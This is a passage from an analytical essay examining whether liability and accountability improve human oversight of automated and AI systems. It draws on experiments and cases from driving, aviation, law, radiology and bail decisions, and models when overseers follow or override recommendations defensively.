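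The benefit of accountability probably depends on what people are accountable for. An employer who judges reviewers by how many cases they finish per hour holds them accountable, but gives them a reason to check less.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

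That result is encouraging, but the students were split among four combinations of reliability and accountability, so each group had only about 13 if the groups were equal. When an aid is wrong 40% of the time, the errors also constantly remind users to check it. Overseeing a machine is harder when it almost never fails, and this experiment didn't include such a machine.

An experimenter can also create more pressure than an overseer feels at work. Wilkins points out that in the earlier research the experimenter was an authority figure who stayed throughout. To see what happens without such a figure present, he had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in both partners'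 scores.

This is weak evidence that accountability works at a distance. Wilkins compared the groups on eleven measures and found significant differences on three. One of the other eight was how prepared people felt to justify their decisions, which was his test of whether they felt accountable. Telling people that nobody is collecting data may also make them try less hard than usual, so the gap may not come from greater effort by the accountable group. He notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments are short.

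### Pilots who already felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits on airline-type flights in a simulator. The flights included events that the automation missed or got wrong. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

The researchers then looked at how accountable the pilots said they felt, whatever group they were in. Pilots who reported a strong sense of accountability checked the automation more.

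This second finding is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that accountability works once a person takes it to heart. The experimenters could randomly choose which pilots to hold accountable, but they couldn't control which pilots felt accountable. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments. Or pilots who had checked carefully may have found it easier to say that they felt accountable. The analysis was also *post hoc*, meaning that the researchers made the comparison after the experiment had failed to show the effect they were testing. With enough comparisons to choose from, some will look significant by chance.

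The main result may reflect how accountable pilots already are. They answer to their airline and the regulator, and they risk their own lives in a crash, so adding an interview to the experiment may change very little. If so, the experiment shows that extra accountability does little for people who already have a lot of it, but it can't show how pilots would behave with none. Making an already liable overseer more liable may likewise have little effect.

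### A notice of responsibility and a warning about errors

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, ran the experiment closest to a recruiter's work under the EU AI Act. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine working in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants had ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated how suitable each one was.

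The dashboard made three mistakes for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening screen gave no sign of these mistakes, and participants had to open the applicants' own pages to find them. The researchers could therefore measure checking by counting the pages people opened.

All participants received basic instructions, and two of the three groups also read additional text. One group was told that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. The other was told that, under Article 22 of the GDPR, they had to verify the ratings and were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

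| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible. People who received it averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the GDPR, compared with 2.6 for people given only the basic instructions. But they did not check significantly more. People warned about errors opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the basic group for the first job, and looked at more of the deepest material for the second.

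Neither message significantly improved the choices, even though people who opened more detail pages tended to choose better (the correlations for the two jobs were 0.49 and 0.34). The basic group already chose correctly more than four times out of five, so there was little room to improve. The group warned about errors still rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did, so an employer who relied on reviewers' confidence would have thought the warning had improved their decisions.

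The study can't rule out a useful effect of responsibility. For the first job, the responsible group opened about two more detail pages than the basic group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about four fewer to eight more. The warning added about seven pages, which is within that range. Kupfer and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the warned and responsible groups. The evidence therefore supports warning people about errors, but doesn't show that a warning works better than responsibility.

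Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons why making people responsible may not have helped. The more likely one seems to be that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so the group with basic instructions may already have felt accountable. The other is that responsibility helps when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the result. That doesn't fit the study's instructions very well, since the researchers had said they would ask people about their reasoning.

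A simpler possibility is that the two messages gave people different information. People who learn that the system makes mistakes have a reason to expect that checking will find some, while people who learn that they are responsible know only that a mistake would be bad for them, not that one is likely. If they trust the dashboard, they can feel fully responsible for a decision and still see no need to check it. Similarly, most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track knew it was their job to supervise the car but expected it to act.

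### When does accountability improve thinking?

Psychologists had studied accountability for years before they applied that work to automation. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the earlier research to identify when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It concludes that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know and who will judge how they decided instead of how things turned out.

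Each condition rules out an easier response. Someone who knows what her boss thinks can simply agree with him. If she doesn't know, she has to anticipate a range of objections, most easily by looking for flaws in her own reasoning. The timing matters because a person who has already committed herself tends to spend her effort defending what she did. Judging the process matters because it tells her what to do better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, quote two earlier researchers who compared accountability for outcomes to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

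*Process accountability* means having to justify how one made a decision, and *outcome accountability* means having to answer for the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014) that process accountability has made people search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and give up failing projects sooner. One proposed explanation is that people who answer for results they can't control may become too anxious to think flexibly, while people who answer for their methods know they will be safe if they follow a defensible one.

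Not every experiment finds this benefit. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify their judgments on randomly chosen trials. This made them less confident but changed neither their accuracy nor how they reached their judgments. The method resembles a random audit, so asking reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions may not improve those decisions.

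Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what the researchers considered a good procedure, so they had to think hard about what would be defensible. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can protect themselves by following it, even if it is a bad one. For example, a recruiter whose manual tells her to open every CV can comply without reading any of them.

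*Do the Right Thing* supports this doubt. In the study, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. A hospital that officially wants its doctors to question an AI tool, but praises those who finish quickly, may find that they work quickly instead of questioning the tool.

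In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) consider "more accountability" too vague to be useful advice. They ask "who must answer to whom for what", under which rules and with what consequences. In some of the studies they review, accountability made people weigh contrary evidence more seriously, but in others it made them more easily distracted by barely relevant information. An overseer who faces more alarms than she can investigate could plausibly be worse off if the pressure makes her attend to all of them.

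### The case for judging results

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence against a general preference for process accountability. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to four groups. One group was accountable for how well their reasoning followed a set of guidelines. Another was accountable only for accuracy, although they had received the same guidelines in training. A third was accountable for both, and a control group for neither. Over ten months in 2014 and 2015, participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

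Accountable forecasters were more accurate than unaccountable ones, and those who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for their reasoning. The gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues think that people judged on results felt freer to experiment and drop methods that weren't working. The advantage of process accountability was that forecasters who had to explain their reasoning shared knowledge in a form that helped others make better forecasts.

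This experiment lasted much longer than a laboratory session, and its participants faced real uncertainty, so it deserves a good deal of weight. But they also got regular feedback on whether they were right, which most overseers lack. A forecaster could learn from dozens of results. Someone who drives for an hour a day in a car that makes one critical error every 167 hours would meet about two such errors in the same ten months. That is too few to teach her much about how well she supervises the car, and if she happens to be watching both times, she may overestimate her ability.

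Outcome accountability might therefore work well for overseers whose mistakes are discovered quickly and often, such as a content moderator who reviews hundreds of posts a day and could see how many of her decisions a second reviewer reversed. It should work much less well for someone guarding against a rare disaster.

### How a lawsuit differs from an experiment

A negligence suit meets the three conditions poorly, though better than it first appears to. In principle, the court judges the overseer's process, because the test is whether she took reasonable care. But an injured person has to bring the suit, so the court normally examines that process only after a bad outcome, when it already knows which of the machine's thousands of outputs was wrong. An overseer who skipped the same check every day for a year without causing harm will probably never have to explain why.

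Legal liability is also less immediate than what faced the students who knew, as they worked, that they would have to answer for their performance. Overseers know in a general way that they could be sued, but for a driver on an empty road a lawsuit is a remote prospect, and any trial may take place years after the crash. The trial in Miami began more than six years after George McGee's crash.

The audience is harder to classify. An overseer can't know what a jury will think, which might encourage careful thought, but she can usually guess what the record should look like because her employer's procedures specify it. Tone also matters. Patil and colleagues note that experimenters can change how people respond to accountability with a few words, for example by asking them to "help us to understand" their views rather than defend them. In litigation, which is adversarial, the person asking the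 questions is trying to show that the overseer was at fault.

A single lapse rarely leads to liability, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the driver of the car that makes one critical error every 167 hours looks at his phone for five seconds at a time, 20 times during an hour's drive each day. There are about 120,000 five-second periods in 167 hours, so the chance that the error falls within any one glance is about 1 in 120,000. At 20 glances a day, it would take over 16 years on average for the two to coincide, and until then he would learn from experience to think that looking away is safe.

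In theory, a large enough penalty can deter people even if it is rare. If a crash would cost a driver $1,000,000, each glance at his phone has an expected cost of about $8, and few messages are worth that much. But his insurer would pay much of the money, and he doesn't do this calculation each time the phone buzzes. A police fine for holding a phone avoids this problem because an officer can impose it whether or not the driver crashes.

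The calculation is less discouraging for decisions people make once, in advance, such as whether to drink before driving or how many cases a reviewer must handle in a day.

### Drivers who were liable all along

Partial driving automation provides a test outside the laboratory, because the driver has always been legally responsible for supervising it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found the controls on Tesla's Autopilot too weak, which led to a recall in December 2023. Tesla had to update the software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. Regulators would have had little reason to demand anything from the carmaker if liability were enough to keep drivers engaged.

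When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it reported that in 59 of the crashes behind this conclusion, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten seconds. Most of the drivers in the crashes it analysed braked or steered too late or not at all. These drivers had not kept watching the road, even though they risked injury or death as well as a lawsuit.

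The evidence shows that a dangerous amount of inattention remains even when drivers are liable, but the crashes don't show that liability has no effect. NHTSA was looking at the drivers who failed, which leaves out the many who were attentive and avoided a crash, perhaps partly because they feared the consequences. There is also no comparison group of drivers who used Autopilot without being liable. The volunteers in Volvo's month-long field trial became more distracted even though they were responsible for their cars throughout, but nobody knows how distracted they would have been if someone else had agreed to pay for any crash.

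CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Tesla as its case study of bias in users, but its framework also covers technical design and organisations. Holding a driver liable directly affects only the driver. The systems that monitor and warn the driver are part of the design.

These systems come closer than a lawsuit to the conditions under which accountability helps. They respond within seconds to nearly every lapse they can detect, and they assess what the driver is doing before any harm occurs. To study how people adapt to them, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings. Drivers usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the steering wheel, and the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64% after the first week.

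Immediate consequences changed the drivers' behaviour quickly. No one has shown that the threat of a lawsuit does the same. But the drivers learned to move the wheel, which was what the car checked for, and that isn't the same as learning to supervise. As the month went on, they also took their hands back off the wheel sooner after a warning stopped. This looks much like the conformity that Patil and colleagues expect from employees who know the approved procedure.

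A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, which a driver can satisfy with a nudge, but Ford's camera misjudged the driver in San Antonio. Eye tracking also can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road expects to have to brake, and some drivers on Volvo's test track crashed with their eyes on the road.

The penalties behind the warnings also matter. McGee's strikeouts gave him prompt feedback, but they were easy to cancel and barely penalised him. He was also liable for an enormous sum, but had almost no chance of owing it on any particular day. Neither the strikeouts nor the liability changed his behaviour. A week-long lockout would have been a far milder penalty than a lawsuit and might well have worked better. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it had not settled whether Tesla's remedy was strong enough. It opened an inquiry into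 the recall at the same time, after more crashes in cars that had received the update.

### Lawyers who don't check citations

Lawyers who use chatbots should be much easier to deter. Looking up a case takes minutes, and they don't have to react in a second or two. The opposing side has good reason to check the citations, so it is likely to find an invented one within weeks. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that she made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. This is a form of process accountability, and she knows about it in advance.

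The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. One of the passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without checking them. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, both for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the court and the airline questioned whether they existed.

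The lawyer who had done the research had known throughout his career that he was responsible for what he filed, but he said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had even asked it whether one of the cases was real. His explanation fits Kupfer's experiment, in which people checked more when they learned that the system made errors.

After Mata was reported around the world, lawyers had little excuse for not knowing the risk, but invented citations kept appearing in court filings. In Johnson v. Dunn, a 2025 Alabama case, a partner at a large law firm added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, although the firm had warned its lawyers about the risk. Judge Anna Manasco wrote that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three of the lawyers involved, removed them from the case and referred them to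 the state bar. She did not sanction the firm because she thought it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct.

By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of decisions from around the world about material that AI had invented. This number alone doesn't show that deterrence has failed. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. And nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, checked the citations and filed a correct document, because a correct citation doesn't show how the lawyer found it.

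Suppose that in one year lawyers file 10,000 documents prepared with AI, and 100 contain a false citation. Two years later, they file 100,000 such documents, and 300 contain one. The number of documents with a false citation has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.3%. Sanctions might explain much of the fall, or the chatbots might have become more accurate. The number of known cases would also rise if judges and opponents got better at finding false citations, even if lawyers were no more careless.

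Judge Manasco's conclusion is therefore reasonable about the lawyers who still end up in court, but those are by definition the ones earlier sanctions failed to deter. To find out whether sanctions deter other lawyers, a court could check the citations in a random sample of all its filings before and after announcing a tougher penalty, and compare the change with the change at a similar court that kept its old penalty.

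## When does liability make overseers defensive?

An overseer who fears blame can check the machine more carefully, but she can also follow its recommendation so that part of the blame falls on the machine, or write a note that will help her lawyer later. *Defensive behaviour* is action that lowers an overseer's own exposure to blame without making harm less likely. How much of it liability produces depends partly on which of her mistakes carry the heaviest penalties.

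### A model of following and overriding

The following model is only an illustration. A machine makes a recommendation, and the overseer must follow it or override it. She thinks the recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong. She incurs a penalty *F* if she follows a wrong recommendation and a penalty *O* if she overrides a right one. Correct decisions carry no penalty.

Her expected penalty is *pF* if she follows and (1 − *p*)*O* if she overrides. If she cares only about protecting herself, she follows whenever *pF* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*O*, which is the same as

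*p* < *O* / (*F* + *O*).

With equal penalties the threshold is 50%, so she follows the machine as long as she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for overriding wrongly is four times the penalty for following wrongly (*O* = 4*F*), the threshold is 4/5, or 80%, so she would follow a recommendation that she thought was 75% likely to be wrong.

Doubling both penalties doesn't change the threshold. Making overseers more liable in general therefore doesn't change which option is safer for them, but penalizing one mistake more heavily than the other does.

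A threshold of 80% is best for the patient if a wrong override does four times as much harm as wrongly following the machine. Patients do worse on average when the penalties are out of proportion to the harms. For example, if both mistakes are equally harmful but *O* is still 4*F*, the overseer follows the machine whenever she thinks it is 50% to 80% likely to be wrong.

### When a bigger penalty buys paperwork

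So far the overseer has taken *p* as given, but she could also check the machine's work. If she cares only about her own exposure to liability, a check is worthwhile when the product of the failure rate, the chance that the check detects a failure, and the penalty avoided exceeds the burden of checking.

Suppose that a machine fails once in 1,000 cases, its overseer pays a $20,000 penalty for each failure she misses, and a check takes $5 of her time. If the check catches half of the failures, it saves her an average of $10 per case and is worth doing. If it catches one in 20, it saves her only $1. Doubling the penalty raises that to $2, still less than the $5 check. The penalty would have to exceed $100,000 before checking was worth her time, and she would still miss 95% of the failures.

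She could instead spend $2 worth of her time to note in writing that she considered the recommendation. Suppose the note cuts her penalty by 30% when something goes wrong.

| What she does | Cost to her | Saving at a $20,000 penalty | Saving at a $40,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that catches half of failures | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| Check that catches one failure in 20 | $5 | $1 | $2 |
| Note that cuts the penalty by 30% | $2 | $6 | $12 |

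The note doesn't prevent any failures, but it protects her after every failure, including those nobody could have detected. When checks work badly, a larger penalty makes the note more attractive, while the check is still not worth doing.

Real overseers don't make these calculations, and most care about the people affected. But clinicians do think about liability when they keep records. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians worried about being sued if they failed to act on a risk score, and one stressed the need to document the reasons for a decision. Such a note can also help the next clinician, so it is purely defensive only if nobody uses it for care.

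### Doctors who reject the AI's advice

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* points out that a patient could sue a doctor for relying on a flawed AI recommendation or, as accurate tools become standard, for ignoring a good one. Legal scholars had expected relying on the AI to be the greater risk when it recommends something unusual, because malpractice law favours standard care.

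*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested that expectation on 2,000 American adults. In the study's scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

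Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to a jury. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less risk for the doctor.

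| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting it was safer for the doctor in all four samples. When it recommended the unusual dose, the Americans in 2020 slightly preferred acceptance, and accepting and rejecting were statistically equivalent in the later samples.

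The ratings also show that standard care doesn't fully protect a doctor when an AI has recommended something else. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had agreed and 4.55 if it hadn't. Agreement with the AI raised the score by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. In the 2023 American sample, agreement raised it by 0.42 points and the standard dose by 0.29. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would strengthen as its use spread. The smaller effect of agreement in 2023 doesn't support this prediction, though differences in how the two studies recruited and screened people might explain the decrease.

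In terms of the model, the doctors who accepted the AI's recommendation had followed bad advice, and those who rejected it had overridden good advice. Jurors therefore seem to make *O* larger than *F* when the AI recommends standard care. But ratings of reasonableness aren't penalties, so we can't infer from them how much larger *O* is. Both studies also used a single story about cancer, with the usual limits of vignettes.

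### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a similar test by a team led by Michael Bernstein. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

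Telling jurors what share of the AI's all-clears were wrong helped the radiologist. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this reduced participants' support for the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect".

These jurors were all judging missed bleeds. A radiologist can also raise a false alarm, but that is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. A missed diagnosis can be expensive. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that payments in radiology malpractice cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025.

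Suppose that the radiologist's penalty for a missed bleed is 20 times her penalty for a false alarm. If the AI flags a scan, *O* is 20 and *F* is 1, so she accepts the flag unless she is more than 95% sure that it is wrong. If the AI clears a scan, *O* is 1 and *F* is 20, so she reports a bleed if she thinks there is even a 5% chance of one. She protects herself best by reporting a bleed whenever the AI flags one or she suspects one herself.

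Patients might want something close to this, since a missed bleed can kill. But false alarms also do harm. In the hypothetical lawsuit, doctors gave the patient a stroke drug that made the bleeding worse, and a false alarm could keep the same drug from a patient who needs it. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the AI wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for radiologists. The AI also caught all 12 of the bleeds that radiologists missed, so ignoring it completely would also harm patients.

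Grayson Baird, who worked on these experiments with Bernstein, believes that disagreeing with AI carries too much legal risk. He told Penn State, in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, that patients suffer anxiety and discomfort from unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. He is predicting this from jurors' answers, since the experiments didn't observe radiologists at work.

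In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a defensive radiologist would still order another scan because of an AI flag they distrusted.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), by the same team, describes an easier form of protection, in which the radiologist reads the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The 282 participants considered the case in which the AI flags the bleed and the radiologist misses it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice.

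The second reading didn't help the patient in the story, but it might help in practice, because a radiologist who commits to her own reading before seeing the AI's answer can't simply adopt it. If so, the step that protects her from jurors would also catch errors, and liability would reward a useful precaution. But if the first reading became a quick glance for the record, it would be no better than the $2 note.

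### Clinicians as liability sinks

The experiments suggest that doctors will protect themselves by following AI. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, however, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) expect many doctors to stop using it. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a group of English hospitals, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

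Their argument starts from how hospitals usually deploy such tools. The software produces a recommendation, and the clinician accepts it or substitutes her own decision. Under guidance for the National Health Service in England, a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. But the clinician often can't tell when the software is wrong. For example, she may not know that a tool for treating diabetes is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Making up her own mind first helps only when her decision matches the recommendation, because if they differ, she still has to choose between them.

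An injured patient can usually sue the clinician and her employer more easily than the software company, particularly in England and Wales, where the product liability statute dates from 1987. Under that statute, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product, and courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, which leaves out later updates. A clinician who loses a case can in principle claim a contribution from the company, but she would have to prove that the company was liable, and the company's contract may rule out such claims. Lawton and colleagues predict that many clinicians will "simply turn off the machine" rather than accept the risk.

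Bernstein's figures allow a rough test of whether working without AI would protect a radiologist. If she misses a bleed without AI, 56% of jurors find against her. If she misses it with AI, 50% do when the software missed it too, and about 75% do when the software found it. Using AI is therefore riskier for her once the software flags more than about 24% of the bleeds she misses. In the diagnostic study, it flagged every one. So a radiologist who intends to ignore the flags is safer with the software off, but one who takes them seriously will miss fewer bleeds, which is better for her and for the patient.

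The argument explains well why claimants sue the clinician but offers little evidence of how clinicians respond. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study of 20 professionals, weakly suggests that clinicians are divided. Three worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool, while two thought its records could help justify their decisions.

Porter and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lawton's, argue that a role is fair only if the person can fulfil it with the support available and it doesn't conflict with her other duties. A clinician's role fails the first condition if she is supposed to catch errors she can't see. It also fails the second if protecting herself means ordering a test the patient doesn't need.

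### What doctors do when patients can't sue

Research on American military medicine, though it didn't involve AI, offers better evidence of how doctors respond to liability. Active-duty personnel can't sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but their dependents can, and so can active-duty patients who go to civilian hospitals.

Frakes and Gruber used these differences to estimate the extent of *defensive medicine*, the care doctors provide because of the threat of a lawsuit. To account for other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they compared the gap between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients with the same gap for dependents and retirees, who could sue in both places. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and patients who had been unable to sue moved to hospitals they could sue.

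NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that both methods gave similar results. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients fared worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions.

If the extra tests did no good, they were defensive in the strict sense. But active-duty personnel are healthier than most patients, so a small benefit from testing could be hard to detect. The published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried. Elsewhere, doctors may earn more by ordering more tests, which makes it hard to separate fear of lawsuits from the wish for income.

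Liability may also reduce treatment. In a second study, *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020), Frakes and Gruber found signs that doctors performed more caesareans when mothers couldn't sue, again with no measurable harm. So whether liability increases or reduces treatment depends on which choice the doctor expects to have to defend. An overseer might likewise follow or overrule an AI tool defensively.

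### Judges and the cover of a recommendation

A recommendation can also reduce the personal risk of making a decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied this using about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face bad publicity or lose an election. If she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. The judge therefore has a personal reason to be harsh.

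Kentucky already had a checklist that scored defendants from 0 to 24 and sorted them into low, moderate and high risk. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the checklist didn't change. If a recommendation affected judges only through the information it contained, those who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before.

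Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of this increase came from the law also requiring judges to consider risk levels, which a few had previously ignored. After adjusting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

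Her explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could say they had done what the legislature advised. In the model, the recommendation lowers *F*. If *F* and *O* had been equal and the recommendation halved *F*, the threshold for following would rise from 50% to 67%. Going against a recommendation may also raise *O*. After someone released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the official risk assessment.

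The data cover judges' decisions but not their reasons. Some judges may have changed their minds about what the law required, without thinking about blame. The paper's current abstract says only that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", whereas the 2025 version refers to judges' liability. That liability does not include damages, since American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. The tool was also far simpler than most AI systems, since it was a list of yes-or-no questions.

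Even with cover, judges still required money bail or detention in more than half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise (they followed the recommendation in 46%, which is 31% plus 15 points). The American Constitution Society (2018) found that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Judges can require money bail less often without reducing incarceration, because many defendants who have to post bail can afford it and go home.

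The cover from blame that the algorithm gave judges was not necessarily harmful, since it seems to have offset a defensive habit of setting money bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A judge who follows such a tool only to protect herself may therefore make better decisions than a colleague who trusts her own judgment. The danger is that she will also follow it when she has relevant information that it lacks.

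### Does prosecution stop people reporting errors?

Overseers can also protect themselves by keeping quiet. Aviation depends on pilots and controllers reporting mistakes and near misses, so that airlines and manufacturers can fix problems before anyone dies. For example, Air France crews had reported icing before Flight 447 crashed.

Prosecutions of aviation professionals are rare, with AIN (2025) counting 57 worldwide between 1956 and 2009. But a few cases can frighten a whole profession, especially if nobody was hurt. The Flight Safety Foundation objected when a Swiss court convicted an air traffic controller over an incident at Zurich Airport in which nobody was hurt, the third such conviction in a year. It warned of a "chilling effect" on safety information, though this is an industry body's opinion rather than a measured effect.

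In *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, Houtman (2009) looked for the effect in the Netherlands. He had spent some 20 years in the aviation police there before moving to air traffic control. In one of his cases, a Delta Air Lines jet had to abort its take-off at Schiphol airport in 1998 because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. A court found two controllers and their assistant guilty of endangering aviation but imposed no punishment, and it acknowledged that conditions in the control tower had been poor.

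Houtman concluded from 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires that tougher use of criminal law had made people in some fields less willing to report incidents. Pilots and controllers told him they reported the incidents that recording equipment would reveal anyway. The model would predict this, since reporting such an incident adds little to the risk of getting caught, while reporting a hidden one creates the evidence.

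However, his evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. People seldom named fear of prosecution as their first reason for not reporting, and they also mentioned shame and the effort involved. Interviews can't show how many reports people would have filed if prosecutors had not been involved.

According to FlightGlobal, a doctoral study by Michaelides-Mateou found that pilots and air traffic controllers were being advised to use their right to silence even with technical investigators, because courts were using the investigators' material as evidence.

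Countries differ in how far they protect people who report honest mistakes. *The Impact of a Legally Defined Just Culture on Voluntary Reporting* compares pilots in Europe, where the law recognises such protection, with pilots in Australia, where it doesn't. Even with this protection, a third of the 539 European pilots admitted to not reporting or underreporting safety information, compared with 53% of the Australians. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't show whether the law explains the gap.

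None of this research concerns AI, and an overseer's incentives might differ. Many AI tools log every recommendation and response, so an overseer can hide less. But a log doesn't usually record that she noticed the software behaving oddly or nearly approved a dangerous dose, so her employer learns those things only if she reports them.

### Evidence that liability improves safety

Liability could still prevent more harm than its side effects cause. In some experiments, students who were held accountable made fewer errors with automated aids. The record of the military hospitals is also a counterargument to Frakes and Gruber. Patrick Malone Law, a firm that represents injured patients, cites a *New York Times* investigation that found little follow-up when these hospitals harmed patients. A former Army medical officer told the *Times* that the patient-safety system "has no teeth".

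One would fear this in hospitals that patients can't sue, but immunity can't be the whole explanation, because dependents and retirees can sue the same hospitals. The firm also has an obvious interest in malpractice suits.

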